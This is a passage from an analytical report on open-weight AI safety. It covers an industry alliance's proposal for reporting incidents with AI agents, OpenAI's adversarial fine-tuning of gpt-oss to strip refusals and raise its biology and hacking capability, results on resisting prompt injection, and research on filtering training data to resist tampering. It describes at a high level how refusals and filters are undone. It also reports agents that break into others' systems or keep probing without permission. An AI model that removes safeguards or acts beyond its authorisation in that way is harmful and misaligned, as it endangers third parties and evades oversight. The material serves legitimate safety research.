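It is unclear how much the Open Secure AI Alliance itself has added. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, published on 4 August 2026, lists Garak and NeMo Guardrails among the alliance's tools, but the AI Alliance's guide for 2024 had already included both Nvidia products. Nvidia's NOOA is newer, but the company released it as a research preview. It lets programmers write an agent as ordinary Python code, so that they can test and review it with the methods they use for other software.

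Uber provided the best evidence that any of this works at scale. It published parts of a system that reconstructs what an agent did, from first prompt to final action, and monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 Uber machines. These figures cover only Uber's own use, so to show that sharing the tool had helped, the alliance would need similar figures from companies that adopted it afterwards.

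### The SAFE guidelines

The alliance's most original work is a proposed system for reporting accidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation published a request for comments on it on 4 August. Companies that find out why an agent failed usually don't share what they learned. SAFE would collect their reports in confidence, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

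Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any incident in which an AI system entered or exploited someone else's computers without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses and keep the prompts, logs and credentials involved. Members would have to report an incident even if the agent's belief that it was inside a simulation might explain it.

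The draft sets these deadlines:

- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reported a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- They send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it.
- They report on repairs within 90 days.

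Such reports could lead to specific advice. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists examples from the draft for agents that reach real systems by mistake: blocking network access by default, listing the targets an agent may test, and stopping it automatically when its permission is unclear. Unlike any scanner, the exchange could lead forty companies to change their settings after another learned this from an accident.

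The organisers compare SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared an agent's logs to a flight recorder. Together, these comparisons conflate voluntary reporting with accident investigation. NASA takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and the US aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Flight recorders matter mainly in accident investigations, where federal investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence.

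SAFE has neither advantage. The draft offers no formal legal protection to a company that discloses something damaging, and the alliance cannot make anyone hand over logs. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but companies that support the principle may well find that their lawyers oppose disclosure after a serious accident.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known accidents, do not belong to the alliance. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invites companies with open or proprietary systems, so both companies could still take part. Without them, SAFE would miss many of the incidents it most needs to study.

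SAFE would also collect less information about open-weight models than about closed ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers has logs and can report what happened. When a criminal uses downloaded weights in an attack, the publisher has no logs, so SAFE would receive a report only if the victim were a member and could tell that an AI agent was responsible. SAFE is a scheme for cyber incidents, so it would largely exclude misuse in biology, the subject of Amodei's strongest argument.

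### Who runs the alliance

Nvidia ran the alliance for about five weeks, then handed it to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. The foundation hosts many projects that competing companies develop together. It vets applicants, and hundreds were waiting in October. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that there were some organisations "you may not want to be part of this."

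The launch announcement included no budget, no required safety test of members' models and no authority over what they release. The SAFE draft adds reporting duties, independent governance and recommendations that members could verify. But even if members adopted the whole draft, it would take effect after an incident or near miss, and it would not give the alliance a vote on whether to publish a model.

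When asked whether the alliance was only symbolic, Weatherford pointed to the number of participants. That is weak evidence, because a company could join at the launch without having to disclose its own failures. He also said that Nvidia wanted "to get ahead of the conversation" about new laws. A political motive doesn't make the tools less useful, but it gives Nvidia a reason to present existing products as a new safety programme.

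Nvidia remained influential after the handover. One day later, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced a $12.93 billion deal for the largest site for sharing open models. Five companies are named as drafters of SAFE: Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. Nvidia may soon own one of the other four. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. The Linux Foundation's neutrality will matter more if members come to depend on Nvidia for both hardware and distribution.

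### What closed developers share

Closed developers also have consortia, which look more like the open ones than one might expect. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings with each other but do not publish them.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A description of a jailbreak that still works would help attackers, and a company will speak more freely if its competitors' customers can't see what it shares. SAFE relies on confidential reports for the same reasons. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether a warning led to a repair. Only the Forum's members know how useful their exchange has been, whereas anyone can run Garak and see whether it finds flaws. The clearest reported result so far is the effort against unauthorised distillation, which also protects members' revenue. The Forum also helped to set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research,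 which is a more public benefit.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) includes both closed developers and supporters of open models. Its founding members in July 2024 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) described three initial projects. One would classify common vulnerabilities and devise a scorecard for monitoring AI systems, another would help companies decide which defences to pay for, and the third would address risks from outside components, including downloaded models. In 2025 CoSAI published free guidance on responding to AI incidents and on digitally signing model files so that users can detect tampering. Closed developers can contribute to this guidance without revealing anything about their weights.

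Closed developers also pay for open security work. In March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others gave $12.5 million through the Linux Foundation, partly to help overworked open-source maintainers sort through a growing number of AI-generated security reports. Using both open and closed models is practical for security teams, and several members of Nvidia's alliance have also joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's closed-access programme. IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* named Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike as participants.

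### Shared tools and divided responsibility

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a capable model. A second company fine-tunes it for customer service, weakens its refusals without noticing, and posts the new version on a hosting site. A criminal downloads that version and uses it to break into a hospital's network.

The publisher can say that its licence forbade this, and the second company can say that it never meant to offer a hacking tool. The host stores millions of models and trained none of these. An alliance that supplied a scanner and a classifier can correctly say that the criminal used neither. Each had some part in what happened, but none can now take the model away from the criminal, and it is unclear which of them should have prevented the attack.

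The tools spread easily because a company that installs Cedar or runs Garak protects its own business, pays no licence fee and needs nobody's permission. But a publisher that withholds a dangerous model loses users and prestige, while most of the benefit goes to others. A voluntary consortium can do little to change these incentives, because members who dislike a strict rule can leave, and competitors who agree to hold back products may face challenges under competition law.

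Open licences contribute to the problem. Mistral released Shieldstral under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that disclaims warranties and most liability. Such terms are reasonable for a safety tool, since few people would give software away if they had to answer for every use of it. But a developer that publishes a powerful model on the same terms gives up control of it and, at the same time, much of its legal responsibility.

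The Frontier Model Forum has no veto over releases either. But a particular company runs each closed model, so when one causes harm, the victims, regulators and other Forum members know whom to ask, even though that company may react slowly or hide its mistakes.

Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that the industry needs agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. Such rules would be workable where a known company operates the agent, whether its model is open or closed. For downloaded weights, they would have to apply to the publisher before release, because the operator may be anonymous or abroad. The AI Alliance has resisted laws that move toward holding publishers liable in this way, and the Open Secure AI Alliance has not proposed an alternative.

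The host can still delete its own copy of a dangerous model. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, Nvidia will make that decision while also selling the chips that many of the models run on.

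## gpt-oss: how OpenAI tested a model it could not recall

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would publish the weights of a reasoning model within the year. OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2. According to ActuIA, Altman postponed the launch in June because of an unexpected research result, and again in July for safety reasons. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his statement that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." He did not know how long the extra safety tests would take.

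OpenAI published two models on 5 August. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip, while gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Both use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Although "oss" usually stands for "open-source software", OpenAI kept the training code and data private.

### Testing the model an attacker would build

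The developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated the danger by measuring how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can retrain such a model, so the version they use may differ from the one the developer tested. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could and measured the result.

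OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its own best training methods. It trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making the model less capable. It then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. OpenAI released neither version.

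OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but OpenAI thought gpt-oss was too far from High in that category for fine-tuning to raise it to that level.

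Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The closed model they used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public version.

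### Biology and hacking scores

PaperNotes' summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives these biology scores out of 100. The expert scores come from OpenAI.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after biology training | Best other open-weight model | o3 without refusals | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about making biological weapons | 0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | about 20 |
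| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 63 |
| Errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

In the first row, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals, but before it taught the model any more biology, the score rose to 62.5. OpenAI tested the model this way because a developer that only counted refusals would have judged it perfectly safe.

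The model did much worse at working out why an experiment had failed. Even after OpenAI trained it on this skill, it still did far worse than the experts. This is reassuring, because someone who understands a procedure on paper may still be unable to make it work. But none of these tests put a novice in a laboratory, so they only indirectly measure how much the model would help one.

The order of the top two models is also uncertain. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by a point on unwritten laboratory knowledge, but the table shows it slightly behind. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the biology version did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

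Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level hacking puzzles stayed below o3's, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most of its failures came from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising ideas, rather than from gaps in security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not on a live network without being noticed.

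OpenAI's training methods were better than most attackers' in August 2025, so its results were a fair estimate of the worst case at that time. Those results cannot be a permanent upper bound, because other people can improve on OpenAI's tests for as long as copies of gpt-oss exist. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was limited and the software they put around the model was simple, and both can be improved.

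### The case for release

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing the models. First, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Second, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do.

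The second ground is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little once the weights are public. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability.

OpenAI's comparison with other open models was strict on gpt-oss. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser, but tested its three competitors without either. With the same treatment, the competitors would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have seemed to add even less beyond them.

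The comparison with o3 makes gpt-oss look safer than it was, because it used a version of o3 that had no refusals and was unavailable outside OpenAI. Attackers had to get past the safeguards on the public version of o3, but they could train the refusals out of gpt-oss on their own computers.

The baseline also changed while OpenAI was testing. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. Then Alibaba and Moonshot published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they had advanced far enough for gpt-oss to make no significant difference. Their publication made the release of gpt-oss easier to justify, although gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

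### How small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues themselves raise the objection that small increases in risk from each release can add up to a large one. They warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach high or critical levels of capability without a clear jump at any point.

Suppose that the open-weight models now available create a 0.2% chance each year of a serious biological attack, and that a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already public. Five companies each publish two models a year, every one slightly more capable than the one before, and each release adds the full 0.1 points. After one year the annual risk is 1.2%. After three years and thirty releases, all allowed under the rule, it is 3.2%, sixteen times the original risk.

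Real tests make this problem worse because they are too imprecise to detect small steps. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several percentage points wide, so several real increases in a row could each look like noise.

An attacker needs only one good model, so a tenth model of equal ability adds almost nothing to the danger from the first nine, and counting releases is a poor way to measure that danger. But the objection is about models that are each somewhat better than the last, and a developer has little commercial reason to publish one that is no better than its competitors'.

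Defenders of the marginal-risk standard can also say that withholding a model would achieve nothing. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K2. This is a good argument for any one company that is behind the leaders, but it does not work for all of them together, because each uses the others' releases to excuse its own.

A more hopeful reply is that society adapts. Software companies fix the flaws that earlier models helped to expose, and firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers more carefully. The risk from an old model may then shrink before the next one arrives. How much this helps depends on whether defences improve as fast as models, which is more plausible for software than for vaccines.

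The most direct answer is a fixed upper limit. In the invented example, a limit of 1% would allow eight releases and stop the ninth, however little it added. Another option is to fix the baseline for a year, so that every developer has to compare its model with those that were public on 1 January. The first release would then use up the entire allowance of 0.1 points. This would be hard on later developers, who might have to withhold a model no more dangerous than one already available.

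OpenAI did apply a fixed limit, since its first reason for releasing gpt-oss was that the model fell short of the High threshold. The objection therefore defeats only part of its case. But one company's limit doesn't bind the others. If a competitor published a model above the threshold, OpenAI could no longer keep that level of capability from attackers by withholding its own models, and it would be under pressure to publish too. People also need to know where a fixed limit lies, and OpenAI had not told the public exactly where High begins.

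### OpenAI as its own judge

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a changing standard, under its own internal framework and without external oversight. OpenAI also had reasons to want a favourable result. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) described the launch as a way for the company to stop being on the "wrong side of history".

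Before the release, OpenAI engaged SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that the company had fine-tuned in a similar way. They also had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

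Some of these changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and separated questions that a model got wrong from those it refused to answer. It also introduced a troubleshooting test whose answers were not online. The reviewers improved the measurements, which gives someone who doubts OpenAI's judgement more reason to trust its numbers.

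The reviewers had much less influence over the decision to release the weights. According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR published this account eleven weeks after the launch. Its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

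METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for classifying a model as High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process that considered test results, possible attacks and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

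A great deal depended on one test, ProtocolQA. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline in the other three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. That was probably the right decision, and o3 also fell short of the experts on the new troubleshooting test. But outsiders could not check how much a shortfall on either test should count, or what combination of scores would have stopped the release.

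METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that they update the thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins. Either arrangement would make it harder for a company to change its thresholds after seeing the scores, without requiring it to reveal how to make a model dangerous.

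METR was also not asked what might happen if the model were improved by someone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined. For example, a biotechnology start-up could retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the new weights. Less capable attackers could then start from a version of the model that OpenAI had never tested.

Independent testers have since had more freedom, at least with closed models. SecureBio writes in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that it took OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance from the model but kept control of its own methods. It also published a full report. But testing a model independently does not give the tester a say in whether it is released. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that impose stricter conditions as models become more capable, and think some weights might eventually be released only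 to verified users. Whether the law should set such thresholds is a separate dispute.

### What happened after the release

OpenAI's competitors published less about the risks of their models. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. The two companies may have tested privately, but outsiders could not know. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its tests, including results that its critics could use. Under a marginal-risk test, however, its caution depended on the choices of companies that disclosed much less, because their models set the baseline.

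People outside OpenAI soon undid the training that made gpt-oss refuse harmful requests. According to Özcan and colleagues, hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared, as OpenAI had expected. This shows that refusals are a weak safeguard in an open-weight model, but it doesn't show how many people used the altered versions or whether anyone was harmed. OpenAI has no logs from downloaded copies, and there is too little public evidence on misuse to tell whether the company correctly predicted that the added risk would be small.

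Legitimate use is also hard to measure, for the same reason. OpenAI's early partners included AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake. They explored fine-tuning the models on specialised material and running them on their own premises to keep data secure.

OpenAI left some known weaknesses in gpt-oss for the businesses that run it to handle. In one test, a user's message tries to make the model ignore instructions from the business that runs it. gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of these attempts, compared with 92% for the closed o4-mini. Businesses can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist attacks better, as OpenAI noted, but each has to do the work itself.

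At the launch, OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in the models, and promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on the findings. This is a good use of open weights, because anyone with the hardware could take part. But the competition came too late to affect the decision to release the models, and could only improve later ones and warn users of these.

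Newer models soon surpassed the ones OpenAI had used for comparison. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, before its release. The model scored higher than every expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods, such as ways to stop people from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

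OpenAI had already tried filtering hazardous biology out of the training data, and had roughly halved the amount it used from several biology collections. It should be harder to teach a model what it never learned than to remove its refusals. But the reduction made no substantial difference. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, the two performed about equally well on biology.

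## Deep Ignorance: removing dangerous knowledge from training data

OpenAI had little success when it filtered biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. The same month, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reported that filtering could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model and slow down anyone who tried to add it later. The team worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open-source language models, and at AISI. They published their models and code so other researchers could test the result, and in 2026 one group cast doubt on part of it.

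### Why the safeguard has to be in the weights

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs an open-weight model can easily disable the classifiers around it. Only a safeguard built into the weights is copied along with the model.

Refusal training changes the weights, but it is easy to undo. A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to withhold some of this knowledge, but does not remove it. Researchers have also tried to suppress particular subjects in a finished model, which is called "unlearning". Casper and colleagues found that even the best of these methods had withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning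 in other researchers' tests, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

Filtering means that the developer deletes documents about a dangerous subject from the data before pretraining, so the model has much less chance to learn it. Someone who later wants to teach the model that subject through fine-tuning has to find suitable texts and train the model on them, instead of simply uncovering hidden knowledge.

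### How the filter worked

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter with two stages. The first stage searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms relatively specific to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had used a language model to extract these terms from 24,453 scientific documents. About 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A classifier then examined the rest to separate documents about the subject from those that only shared some of its vocabulary.

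Searching for words takes little computation, and the classifier had to process only the flagged documents. The whole filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training and ran in about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same amount of text. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, the team removed every document flagged by the word search, without using the classifier. This cut about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the higher-quality material used at the end. A milder version used the classifier on the flagged documents in the final material and kept nearly half of them. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so it also discarded many harmless documents.

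### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They did not test whether a model could help make a weapon. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that did not show the options together.

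The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering had little effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology texts. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly weakened circuit breaking. A business that adapts a filtered model is therefore less likely to weaken the safeguard by accident.

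An attacker could still afford to undo the filter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing, since WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. This is plausible for a lone amateur, but a state or a well-funded group could pay experts to produce the material. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

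The result for gpt-oss also shows that the success of filtering depends on how a developer does it. OpenAI only halved its biology collections, whereas the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed everything the word search flagged. A large model may learn a subject well from half the documents, and the browser OpenAI gave its biology model could have supplied some of the missing facts.

### What filtering leaves behind

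A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, so combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. But every combination failed when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

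If the missing information is easy to find, the model adds little. The harder case is a novice who does not know what to search for or which paper to trust. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and models may also search better in fields they know. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one. The researchers knew of no direct test of this in large models.

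Filtering seems to work for detailed scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, because a model does not need precise facts to be abusive. Cybersecurity is difficult because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, and much of the skill they need is ordinary programming. Removing everything relevant to hacking might leave a model that is bad at writing software. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

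Another weakness is that a developer has to decide what to remove before training starts, and may learn only at the end of a long and expensive run that the filter missed something.

### Removable compartments

Filtering produces a single model that lacks the same knowledge for every user, but a laboratory developing vaccines may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from everyone else. Training a separate frontier model for each kind of customer would cost too much. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposed a way to get several versions of a model from one training run. The researchers came mostly from AE Studio, a software and research company, and worked with Anthropic. Amodei appears to have had this kind of research in mind when he wrote that training methods might make open weights safer.

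Their method, called GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. Suppose one group is for virology. Training then works roughly like this:

1. When the model is training on general text, the general weights learn as usual. The researchers sometimes switch on one of the extra groups as well, so that the model works with or without it.
2. When it is training on virology text, the model uses both its general weights and the virology group to make predictions. The virology group always learns from the text. The general weights learn from it only part of the time.
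3. Afterwards, the developer can delete the virology group and most of the specialised knowledge with it, or keep the group for trusted users.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Each subject can be kept or removed, so one training run gives 16 possible versions. Deleting the weights for a subject worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Producing five versions by filtering took five times as much computing as the single run.

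GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. A developer needs to know which documents are about virology before it can filter them or send them to the right group, and nobody can label a huge collection perfectly. When the researchers removed half the labels, filtering left the model as good at the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) had introduced an earlier version of the idea to deal with this problem. Once a group begins to specialise in a subject, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns about it from unlabelled documents too.

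Even the better figure is far from complete ignorance. Some of the remaining ability is only knowledge of English and of how scientific papers are written, which helps a model predict the next word of any paper. The researchers measured next-word prediction and did not ask the model to do anything useful or harmful, so it is hard to say how much practical help would remain. Because their cybersecurity texts were research papers, the experiment does not settle whether a developer can remove hacking skill from a model that still programs well.

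GRAM resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the test was mild. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens for each subject, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge. GRAM has also been tested only on fairly small models, the largest with 5 billion weights. Its advantage over an ordinary model of the same size grew as the models got bigger, but the bigger GRAM models still knew more about the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. The researchers had not worked out how to combine GRAM with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

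Open-weight developers could publish a copy without the sensitive groups and keep the complete model on their own servers for vetted laboratories. This would reduce the conflict between open release and legitimate specialist work. But a thief could take the complete weights, which would not exist if the developer had used ordinary filtering.

### What later tests found

Several studies in 2026 supported the claim that filtering weakens a model in the chosen subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Earlier researchers had removed whole documents, but Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases so that they could keep the harmless parts of a document with a few unwanted sentences. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an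 unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, which answers a worry that a model has to understand a subject to refuse it.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, reported less encouraging results on durability in protein models, which biologists use to predict how proteins behave and which developers usually release with open weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected other tasks. But most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and for some others the filter made almost no difference. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for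 about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested a way to make filtering harder to undo, also using medicine as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At regular intervals during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. With a model of about a billion weights, an attacker then needed about 2 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, 20 times as much as after filtering alone. This figure can't be compared with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different subjects and measures of success. But it does show that a defense can multiply an attacker's work many times and still leave the total small.

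Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged *Deep Ignorance* most directly, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They downloaded the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that changing the attack conditions could shrink or even reverse the filtered model's advantage. They concluded that removing the knowledge may have contributed little or nothing to the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues had measured.

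That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment. Rosati and colleagues ran each attack three times, for only 293 steps. On questions that the attack had not covered, the filtered model scored 45% under normal conditions and 54% under the least favourable ones, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model. Most of the gap disappeared, but perhaps not all of it. They weakened the claim about how long the filtered model's ignorance would last, which is the main reason for an open-weight developer to choose filtering over refusal training. They did not dispute that the model knew less when it was released.

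### What developers report doing

Few open-weight developers have said much about any of these methods. Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released general models in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model. They looked for five kinds of safeguard, using download figures from October 2025:

| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it |
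|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after hostile changes | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

Only OpenAI reported testing an altered model, for gpt-oss. IBM gave data selection its own section in its report on Granite 3.3, but Alibaba and Google gave it at most three sentences. Some of the six described data from later stages of training, and filtering that data is less likely to leave a lasting gap in what the model knows. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five.

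Developers may do more than they report, and Casper and colleagues warn against using their survey as a scorecard. Some developers may also have changed their practice since. Z.AI staff helped write the risk management framework that Tse and colleagues published about a year after the survey. Still, outsiders cannot check a safeguard that nobody describes. Casper and colleagues also think private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open weights.

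### What openness contributed

Rosati and colleagues could challenge *Deep Ignorance* because they had both the filtered model and an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Anyone can download gpt-oss, but OpenAI has not published an unfiltered version for comparison, so outsiders cannot measure what its filter did. O'Brien and colleagues also released their training data and the code for their filter, which lets other researchers look for dangerous documents that the filter missed.

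Closed developers could have done much of this work, and they did some of it. Later in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described similar work at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing while preserving its useful abilities. O'Brien welcomed the similar results in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. Rathi, who also works at Anthropic, published code with Radford, and Roland and colleagues published theirs too. A company can evidently share research on small models without publishing the weights of its flagship model.

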